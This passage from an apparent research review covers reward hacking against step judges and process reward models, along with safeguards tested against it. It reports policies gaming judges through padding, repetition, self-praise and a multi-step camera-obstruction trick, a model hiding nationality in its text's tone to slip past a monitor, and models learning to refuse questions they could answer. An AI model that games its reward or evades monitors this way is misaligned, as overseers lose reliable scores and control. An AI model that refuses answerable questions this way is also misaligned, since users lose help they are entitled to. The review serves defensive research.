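If six steps average 0.6 and the policy adds three restatements that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7. If the restatements scored 0.5, the average would fall. In both cases, adding them would raise the sum of the scores but not the minimum. The one-word steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment scored far below the opening steps, so they would have lowered an average, though they raised the total. However, a policy can also raise its average by leaving out the difficult steps.

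Reordering steps weakened the correlation between score and correctness, which fell from 0.381 to 0.229 for Math-Shepherd. Shihab and colleagues report that the scores of wrong solutions drifted upwards while those of right solutions stayed roughly the same. They attribute the weaker correlation to random noise, but noise unrelated to correctness would have affected both groups alike. Because reordering mainly raises the scores of wrong solutions, it can produce false positives, and a policy could learn to do it.

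The changes affected a prompted judge less than they affected the PRMs. Shihab and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a general model, to judge the same solutions, and none of the three changes lowered its correlation of 0.340 by more than 0.014. The weakness may therefore come from the way developers train PRMs, although a test of one small judge is weak evidence for this.

A policy may not find every weakness in its judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this with judges of whole mathematical answers. It multiplied how often the policy produced a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. If the judge always accepts a trick but the policy tries it only once in 10,000 answers, the product is 0.0001. A trick that appears once in 100 answers and works half the time has a product of 0.005, so the policy should exploit it sooner.

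In all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Predicting the flaw that the judge accepted most often would have been correct in only six. The researchers had planted these patterns in the policy by fine-tuning, so the runs don't show how often a policy would exploit a judge unaided. The results suggest that the same judge may be safe for one policy and unsafe for another.

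### Refusals learned from twelve answers

Rejecting good answers can also do lasting harm if the rejections fall mostly on one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to either answer a factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

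In one set of runs, another language model judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers during training. The judge was made strict, so it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

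The model could still produce most of the answers. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states whose capitals it had previously declined to name.

Very few examples caused this. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. The model answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The judge gave a probability of 0.96 that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but at this strictness it accepted only answers above 0.98.

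To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it had known when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. Even when the judge was less strict and accepted as many answers as the true answer key did, changing the 12 verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

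The trained model treated former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. Of the correct capitals that Llama gave, one judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 89% and 5% of these questions, respectively. The average rewards could explain this. A right answer earned 0.16 for a former state and 0.54 for a present-day one, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". The model could not predict the verdict on each new question, but it could recognise which kind of state the question was about, so its best choice was to refuse nearly all questions about former states and answer nearly all questions about present-day ones.

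Strictness accounts for some of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained models with the true answer key but rejected extra answers at random, until these models said "I don't know" as often overall as the models trained with strict judges. With this training, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 89–98% under the strict judges. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 19%, compared with 53–82%. Which answers the judges rejected therefore mattered a great deal, but a developer who makes any grader stricter should expect some loss of this kind.

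Using several judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The two models trained on this vote refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals. One reason is that judges from different companies tend to reject the same answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

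A majority vote would not have helped much here, even if the judges had been independent. Voting reduces errors that each judge makes less than half the time, but makes errors more common if each judge makes them more than half the time. At this strictness, the individual judges rejected 55–87% of correct answers about former states. If five independent judges each rejected 70% of them, a majority would reject 84%.

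The models memorised most of the single wrong answers that a judge accepted for the training questions, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Preferences about form did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits the idea of an exploitable error, since a model can deliberately repeat an error only if it can recognise the trigger in the question or in its own writing.

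Models trained with the strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy and the refusal rate would have missed the loss of nearly a whole category.

An agent could develop a similar fault if its judge regularly marked down one kind of action, such as opening drawers that turn out to be empty. The agent might then stop searching drawers even when a task required it. The tests with planted errors suggested that a policy learns nothing in an area where the checker rejects everything. But Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and an agent does not usually earn half a point for declining to act, so the effect may be weaker in agents.

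### What developers have reported

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known case of a developer turning away from step rewards. For the first version, R1-Zero, the team used rules that checked the answer and its format. They had tried PRMs early in the project and given them up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires the developer to keep retraining the reward model.

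Later experiments do not support a claim as strong as "inevitably". In agent tasks, Liu and colleagues improved on outcome rewards alone by adding step scores, and Cheng and colleagues avoided collapse in one setting by rewarding correct answers on a tenth of their mathematics problems. However, those runs were far smaller than DeepSeek's, and a longer run gives a policy more opportunity to find a flaw in the reward model.

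DeepSeek did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, and its report describes reward hacking there too. The policy learned to write responses that the reward model rated highly but that did not match what people preferred, and its performance on complex reasoning suffered. Because this reward model scored whole responses rather than steps, the result supports a general distrust of learned rewards more than a specific objection to PRMs.

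Developers of web agents have often judged whole attempts. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on live websites. In their main runs, GPT-4.1 judged whether each completed attempt had succeeded, and GRPO gave every turn of the attempt the same advantage. The main text contains no argument against step scores, but cost may have been a consideration. A typical training run needed 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545. Attempts averaged 9 to 14 steps, so judging every step separately at the same price per call would have cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000.

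Yang and colleagues tried cheaper judges. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B without training it to judge, the agent's training reward rose higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its success on live websites was much lower. They call this reward hacking, although they don't describe what the agent had learned to do.

They then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on 12,500 of the agents' attempts, using GPT-4.1's verdicts as labels. An agent trained with this judge succeeded on 68.3% of tasks, averaged over three collections, compared with 68.4% for an agent trained with GPT-4.1. The untrained judge also had 8 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain its failure. Of these developers' experiments, this is the closest to a controlled comparison. It involves an interactive agent, but the judges scored only finished attempts.

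In another test with a good judge, Yang and colleagues updated the policy three times on each batch of attempts instead of twice. The training reward stayed high, but success on live tasks peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to reusing old attempts too often, so the fault may lie in the training procedure rather than the judge.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team, describes a model that learned to please its judge. The model simulates an agent's surroundings rather than acting as the agent. It predicts what a terminal, phone or website would show after a given action. During reinforcement learning, a judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. The model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded and that every field was correctly filled in. It also learned to repeat key terms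 from the judge's instructions.

Real software sometimes prints messages like these, which may be why the judge accepted them. An agent that describes its own work can mislead a judge in a similar way, as in the earlier example of false announcements about the mug.

The Qwen team responded by basing part of the reward on programs that check the output against fixed rules. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right, and it passed only the predicted output to the judge so that the model's private reasoning could not influence the score. The team says the fixed rules reduced reward hacking, but its account of the problem doesn't include figures for how common self-praise was or how much each measure helped.

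The same team also tried a judge that was too strict. Its task was to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training made almost no progress. The judge often rejected predictions that were very close or even identical to the real output, so the model had no reliable way to earn a reward.

The main failure in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is repetition. The model they trained was itself a judge, which compared two replies, criticised them and chose the better one. It earned a reward for the right choice and a further reward if its criticisms resembled those written by people. Wang and colleagues first measured this resemblance by recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to list as many criticisms as possible, which raised its reward, but it did worse on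 benchmarks.

They switched to the F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one. Suppose a person made two criticisms and the model makes 20, including both of those. Recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1, so F1 is 0.18. That removes the reward for long lists. But in longer runs, the model began to repeat the same criticism. Its responses became very long and the reward for its criticisms kept rising, while it chose the better reply less often.

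Repeating a criticism could raise F1. Suppose the model and the person each make two criticisms, and one of the model's matches one of the person's. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model writes the matching criticism ten times, and the scoring model counts each copy as a match, precision rises to 10/11 and F1 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues gave the extra reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so the copies would raise that reward from 0 to the full amount. They dealt with this by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

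Wang and colleagues also used a learned reward model to predict how closely the criticisms would match human ones. It became less accurate as training continued if they left it unchanged, but stayed accurate if they kept updating it on the policy's latest output. As a way to do without an external scoring model, they point to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which a model verifies its own mathematics. DeepSeek therefore returned to having a model check reasoning after giving up PRMs for R1.

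### Five mechanisms and where they have appeared

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classifies reward hacking by what the policy exploits. A policy may exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the environment that supplies the evidence. The NetHack agent that hallucinated until another creature looked like the oracle is close to tampering, because it changed the evidence used by the success test.

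For step judges, it is more useful to sort the failures by how the score and the quality of the work come apart, since a developer would look for each one in a different place:

- Style: the policy changes its wording, length or format, and the score rises without any improvement in the work.
- Empty safety: the policy avoids anything that the judge could mark as wrong, and so avoids the task.
- Repetition: the policy repeats something that the judge has already rewarded.
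- Inherited blind spots: the judge keeps rejecting good work of one kind, and the policy gives up that kind of work.
- Drift: the policy moves away from the examples on which developers trained or tested the judge, and the scores become less accurate.

Drift can overlap with other failures. A judge loses accuracy as the policy drifts, and the policy may then discover a style or a form of repetition that nobody had tested.

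Some of the evidence from outside mathematics and question answering comes from agents whose weights did not change. Wahi describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions of a defect-finding agent. The new instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge scored highly. The judge's scores rose, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. A policy in training could learn the same habit, because the habit would earn the same reward.

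Repetition can also mislead the judge of an interactive agent. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example in which the judge checks for repeated attempts to fix a problem, and the agent satisfies it by running the same test command repeatedly. The paper presents this as something an agent can do and does not report how often it happens.

Choudhury's success rate most likely fell because the policy drifted away from the behavior the reward model was trained on, although the policy may instead have learned a simple trick that exploited the reward model. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, a web-agent system that limits this drift by training its reward model on the current policy's attempts. They still consider it an open problem whether judges stay reliable during long training runs.

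| Mechanism | Mathematics, question answering or other text | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Tiwari and colleagues; Yue and Vance (longer answers); *Qwen-AgentWorld* (self-praise) | Wahi, with changed instructions instead of training |
| Empty safety | Tiwari and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Not seen in these studies |
| Repetition | Gao and colleagues (padding); Wang and colleagues (criticisms) | *Lean4AgenticRL*, as a possibility |
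| Inherited blind spots | Yue and Vance | Not seen in these studies |
| Drift | Wang and colleagues (reward model left unchanged) | Choudhury, probably |

The table omits the failure of Yang and colleagues' web agent with the untrained judge because they don't report what the agent did, so the failure could belong in any of several rows. It is still good evidence that an interactive agent can learn to please a judge.

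The gaps in the right-hand column are weak evidence that agents are safe from these failures. Liu and colleagues, for example, combined step scores with a reward for the final outcome, so an agent that made no mistakes but never finished the task would still lose the outcome reward. Without a reliable outcome reward, an agent could keep inspecting the room because each inspection looks reasonable. Researchers also need a trustworthy measure of success to notice that an agent is pleasing its judge without completing the task, and such a measure is easier to obtain for a mathematics answer than for a task on a live website.

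Some of these failures, such as a one-sentence answer or the same command 20 times in a row, would be easy to spot by reading the agent's attempts. An inherited blind spot is harder to notice because each refusal or avoided action can look sensible, so a developer would have to compare success rates for different kinds of task. Drift is even harder to detect from the scores alone, as Choudhury found with his ensemble of PRMs.

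## Experiments on safeguards

Developers can limit the damage from a judge's errors by giving its scores less influence, making it harder to fool, or changing which rewards are used to train each step. Researchers have seldom tested these safeguards against a policy that was exploiting its judge. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

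### Letting outcomes overrule the judge

If a developer has a reliable outcome reward, the simplest protection is to limit what the judge can add to it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) does this for agents that repair software and work in a command-line terminal. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking a fix. A language model turns each stage's goals into conditions in Lean, a formal language for programs and proofs, and assigns each step of the attempt to a stage. Ordinary code checks the conditions it can, and a language-model judge decides the rest.

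The outcome α is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. The stage score β is +1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 if it did not. Every step in the stage then gets

r = α + wβ, where w = 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one

Steps in a successful attempt therefore get 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in a failed attempt get −0.8 or −1.2, so the judge cannot raise the score of a failed attempt above that of a successful one.

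Simple programs also check for commands that accomplish nothing, such as the third identical command in a row, a command that only waits, or one that prints a fixed message. A step with such a command gets a reward of −1, or stays at −1.2 if it already had that reward. The checks never increase a reward, so the policy cannot gain reward by exploiting them.

The method uses stage scores and penalties only when every attempt at a task failed or at least 75% succeeded. Otherwise, outcomes differ enough to guide training, so every step gets α.

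The cap gives limited protection because the algorithm standardises rewards across steps in the same stage. If every attempt fails, α is the same everywhere and cancels. For example, if half the steps have a reward of −0.8 and half have −1.2, the mean is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would give the same advantages. The same cancellation happens when every attempt succeeds. The cap therefore matters only when at least 75% of attempts succeed but some fail. On tasks the policy always fails, the judge and the command checks determine everything it learns.

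In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, outcome-only GRPO improved for 15 updates on software repair, then fell back to roughly its starting level by update 20. The full method improved throughout the 30 updates, rising from 44.0% before training to 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. On terminal tasks, it passed the best outcome-only result within the first 30 of 80 updates. The outcome-only run on software repair is a weak comparison because it collapsed so early, and the results appear to come from one run per method.

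The ablation of the command checks is more informative. Without them, the same training reached only 49.4%. The policy learned to satisfy the judge with printed messages and repeated commands that changed nothing, and it issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. This is direct evidence that an interactive agent can exploit its step judge through repetition, which the previous section listed only as a possibility. With the checks in place, this behaviour almost disappeared. But the checks cover only tricks the developers anticipated, and the penalty has no effect in a failed stage of a failed attempt, because the reward is already −1.2.

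The other ablation removed the plan from the untrained model, which lowered its success rate from 44.0% to 42.4%. Neither ablation tests the cap or the 75% rule separately, so their contribution is unknown. Longer training raised the same model's success rate to 64.2%, and raised a 27-billion-parameter model's from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a collection of 89 terminal tasks. These gains are relative to the models before training, not to models trained only on outcomes.

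The judge was fairly accurate on attempts from the training set. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 stage scores and disagreed with 4.84% of them. The researchers checked 60 of these reviews by hand and found no mistakes. Many of the judge's errors arose because the record of a stage was longer than the 16,384 tokens the judge received.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the step scorer an even smaller role, and test it in mathematics. They use a PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails, which is when GRPO otherwise learns nothing. If some attempts succeed, only correct answers count. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy were:

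| Reward | GSM8K, grade-school problems | MATH-500, harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 71.11% | 39.80% |
| PRM only (product of the step scores) | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| Correct answers, with the PRM product if all attempts fail | 71.00% | 39.60% |
| VeriGate: correct answers, with step-by-step PRM credit if all attempts fail | 72.10% | 41.60% |

The first two rows are separate training runs, so the gap on GSM8K is a difference between two rewards, not a drop during one run. The damage depended on the policy. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 92.00% on GSM8K when trained with only the PRM's rewards, and 92.33% when trained with correct-answer rewards.

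The PRM still has plenty of influence under this rule, since before training the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. Its accuracy may have held up because habits learned on hard problems also appear on easier ones. A policy that learned to write one safe sentence and stop would lose reward on problems it could have solved. That protection would weaken if the policy learned to recognise the problems it always fails and behaved differently on them. Yue and Vance's models learned a similar distinction when they refused questions about former states but answered questions about present-day ones.

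VeriGate improves on correct-answer rewards by about 20% on average, but that figure averages percentage changes, including an 84% gain on a small set of competition problems. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points. The method also brings back an incentive to pad solutions, because it credits each step with the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones. If one failed solution has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the short solution and fall from 3.0 to 0.5 in the long one. The average of all nine sums is 1.5, so only the first three steps of the long solution are above average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all of a problem's sums by the same amount or factor does not affect training, but padding one solution does not raise them all equally.

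They also scored the trained policies with a second PRM that had not been used in training. On hard problems, the PRM-only policy averaged 0.51 from its training PRM and 0.03 from the second PRM, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A large gap between two such scores could help developers detect reward hacking, although Choudhury's ensemble of PRMs did not reveal it. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the second PRM's higher score for VeriGate's policy did not reflect more correct answers.

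### Keeping the judge current

An outcome reward does not stop a judge from becoming less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The test compared fixed models, not stages of one training run, but it suggests that as a policy improves, its judge may become more likely to accept its mistakes.

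Retraining the judge on the policy's latest attempts is meant to counter this drift. Choudhury's household agent improved again each time he trained a new PRM on fresh rollouts, and *RLAnything*'s policy did slightly better when its judge was also trained. Both methods used true outcomes to correct the judge.

Retraining without true outcomes is less reliable. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a model earned reward for its own confidence in an answer. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the confidence scores, they became exploitable by about step 100, while scores from the current model held up for the full 150 steps. In longer runs by other teams, the current model's scores also led to collapse. When models learned from their own majority answers, the share of correct rewards in one run fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another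 study, outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

Limiting how far the policy moves in each round leaves time to correct the PRM by retraining it. Choudhury penalises distance from the previous round's policy, which slows the exploitation of an error but doesn't cap it. For example, if the PRM scores a useless step 0.05 higher than a good one and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the standard formula for KL-penalised training implies that one round multiplies the odds of the useless step relative to the good one by e^(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. If the same error survives five rounds, the odds rise about twelvefold. Penalising distance from the original policy instead would keep the increase at a factor of 1.65, but it would also restrict how much the policy could improve. Choudhury's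 results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the retrained PRMs.

### Training a judge against its own mistakes

A PRM trained on a fixed set of errors may accept errors outside that set. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a second language model keeps generating new errors by rewriting correct steps from mathematical solutions. This generator receives a reward of +1 if the new step is wrong but the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

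The PRM and the generator take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of errors. On a problem about dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later it made subtler mistakes, such as taking a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

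Juneja and colleagues used the resulting PRM, called APRM, to train a 12-billion-parameter policy with GRPO:

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench, a test unlike the training problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| PRM trained on examples from tree search | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% |

Final accuracy was clearly higher with APRM, but the experiment did not test for reward hacking. When APRM guided a search with fixed policies, the paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the best other trained PRM. An unweighted average of the benchmark scores in the paper gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

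The generator changes one step of a correct solution at a time, so the PRM trains on few examples of a policy stopping after a single harmless sentence. A program labels each rewritten step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could mark an unusual but valid step as an error. APRM also accepted some solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the policy applied a test for alternating series to a series that did not alternate, a mistake that a policy could easily repeat.

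Gupta and Joshi test more directly whether this kind of training stops reward hacking. In five of ten runs on mathematics, the policy collapsed after finding answers that its judge wrongly accepted, mostly empty ones. The researchers then searched for short strings that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. This training cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. However, a fresh search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy had not found these strings, but the runs do not show whether it would have with more training.

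### Calibrated scores

Some judges rank answers well but give scores that are too high or too low. A *calibrated* judge's scores match observed success rates, so about 70% of the answers that it scores at 0.7 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested such a judge on finished mathematical answers. It estimates the probability p that an answer is correct, without seeing the right one. The adjusted score is

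r = σ(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556)

where σ is the logistic function. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes 0.71, for example. The two constants come from 1,024 labelled answers by four other models, and they stayed fixed during training.

Training on these scores raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on an answer key. Random rewards raised it to only 72.8%. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of the growing overestimate that reward hacking would cause. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked this on 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, which is a much better test than a fixed benchmark.

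The experiments did not test the effect of calibration, because every judge used in training had been calibrated. The comparison judge used the same underlying model but read out its probabilities differently. Its scores were less accurate during training, yet its policy reached 75.5%, and a single run is not enough to distinguish that from 76.8%. The run also lasted only 100 steps, whereas some policies in an earlier study with planted biases needed more than 400 steps to learn an exploit.

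The calibration did not hold on harder problems. On 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The trained policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. A developer would need new labels from tasks that the policy usually fails, and these labels may be hard to get on a live website.

For these problems, the researchers also tried giving wrong answers partial credit of up to 0.5, based on the expected share of steps before the first error. A six-step solution gets 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.25 if the judge is certain that the first error is in step 4. The cap affects training even when every answer is wrong, because the algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Padding could still raise the credit, since adding six correct but pointless steps before the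 error would bring it to 0.5 × 9/12 = 0.375.

The policy did not learn to pad in 50 training steps. With partial credit added to the answer key, it reached 75.7%, indistinguishable from the 75.3% with the answer key alone. But the judge did find real errors. When the policy restarted failed solutions just before the step the judge had flagged, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

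### Several judges

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models were wrong on the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 would mean no relationship. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

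k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the set), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even requiring all nine to agree would not catch these cases. The panel labelled fixed items rather than scoring an agent's steps, so the exact figures may not apply to agents. But a policy is most likely to exploit a panel's correlated errors, because if only one judge is fooled, the others outvote it.

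Gupta and Joshi found mixed results for methods that try to account for errors that judges share. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two known tricks for fooling judges. Another study found that such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between ordinary voting and independent votes. None of these methods was tested during training. Yue and Vance trained models with a majority vote of five judges, and the models still learned to refuse questions they could answer.

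### Rewarding each step without later rewards

A policy can also earn an undeserved reward by preparing for it several steps ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps and no single step would be enough. For example, an agent might disable a camera and then collect a reward that the camera would have prevented it from getting. An overseer may not recognise the first step as preparation for the second.

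Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its return, which includes later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with

r_t + A_t

where A_t is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a language model. The policy can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer when it takes them.

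In the mug task, the wandering agent could gain reward by leaving the microwave because coming back earned another 0.2. MONA doesn't count that later 0.2 towards the reward for leaving. At the microwave, leaving therefore earns 0 and heating the mug earns 0.2, so the agent heats the mug.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in general, for a simplified model of the agent's incentives, that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what the action will achieve. An agent that falsely announces that the mug is hot gains the reward in a single step, so MONA would not stop it.

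The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three environments, giving both the same step rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1.0, and the code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, crediting the easy tests with 2.0 and the thorough ones with 1.6, while MONA counts only the test score and credits both with 1.0. In ten runs of each method, the model learned to write easy tests under ordinary training and earned more measured reward. Under MONA it earned less but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

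*Lean4AgenticRL* faces a similar risk because its agent writes the plan it is later judged on and could make the stages easy. The paper trains the agent's plan-writing only on the final outcome, so stage scores do not directly reward an easy plan.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, without triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, this model's decisions became much less accurate, but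 the MONA model's did not. The MONA model's score was about the highest possible without using nationality.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one block, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block. With longer planning horizons, the agent learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

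These environments were designed to allow hacking. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the model was initially instructed to write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement during training. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter for an agent working on ordinary software or websites.

#### What the forecast has to get right

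Since real results no longer correct the policy, MONA depends on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer rates searching drawers as a waste of time, the policy will stop searching them, and failing to find the mug will not change that. In the programming example, an overseer that gave thorough tests a score of 0.9 because they looked more error-prone would still steer the policy towards easy tests under MONA.

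In the camera environment, the forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the fully short-sighted agent became less reliable. Letting it count rewards a few steps ahead restored good performance. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn the trick. In a real task, a developer would not know in advance which horizons would work.

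Letting an overseer improve its forecast by watching what happens next also weakens the protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision after each rewrite and using the result as the approval. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, this time in a way that influenced the frozen copy.

This limits a common safety argument for step supervision, that it rewards methods people approve of instead of whatever produces a good result. Agents given ordinary training in these experiments also received step rewards, and they still learned to hack. The protection came from keeping later rewards and observed results out of each step's credit. The value models from Choudhury and from Xi and colleagues learn from outcomes, as does iStar, and vivo's judge reads what happened after each action, so none of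 them meets MONA's conditions. A prompted judge could meet them if it scored each action before seeing the result and training did not add later scores to that action's credit.

Outcome anchoring is appropriate when the final check is harder to fool than the judge, while MONA helps when the policy can manipulate the final check but the overseer can still recognise a sensible step. However, MONA prevents the policy from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

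### Safeguards and the failures they target

The table also includes potential-based shaping and minimum-form scores, which change how training uses step scores.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Tested inside agent training? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped stage scores, used when outcomes are uninformative (*Lean4AgenticRL*) | Style, empty safety | Yes, but only together with other changes | The cap has no effect when every attempt fails |
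| Penalties for useless commands (*Lean4AgenticRL*) | Repetition | **Yes, with an ablation** | Tricks that the rules don't cover |
| PRM used only when every attempt fails (Agrawal and colleagues) | Style, empty safety | No, mathematics | The PRM has full control on the hardest problems |
| Minimum-form scores; potential-based shaping | Repetition | No for minimum-form scores; shaping only in modified form | Empty answers; scores for wording |
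| Retraining the judge on new attempts (Choudhury; *RLAnything*) | Drift | **Yes** | Needs reliable outcomes |
| Limiting each round's policy change (Choudhury) | Drift | Yes, but not separately | Small changes add up over rounds |
| Adversarial training (Juneja and colleagues) | Errors missing from the PRM's training data | No, mathematics | Hacks that contain no wrong step |
| Calibrated scores (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | Overconfident scores, drift | No, mathematical answers | Calibration fails on harder problems |
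| Several judges (Yue and Vance; Choudhury's ensemble) | Random errors, inherited blind spots | Only as a warning system, which failed | Shared errors |
| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | Multi-step hacks | Partly, in two-step language tasks and a small grid | Single-step hacks and wrong forecasts |
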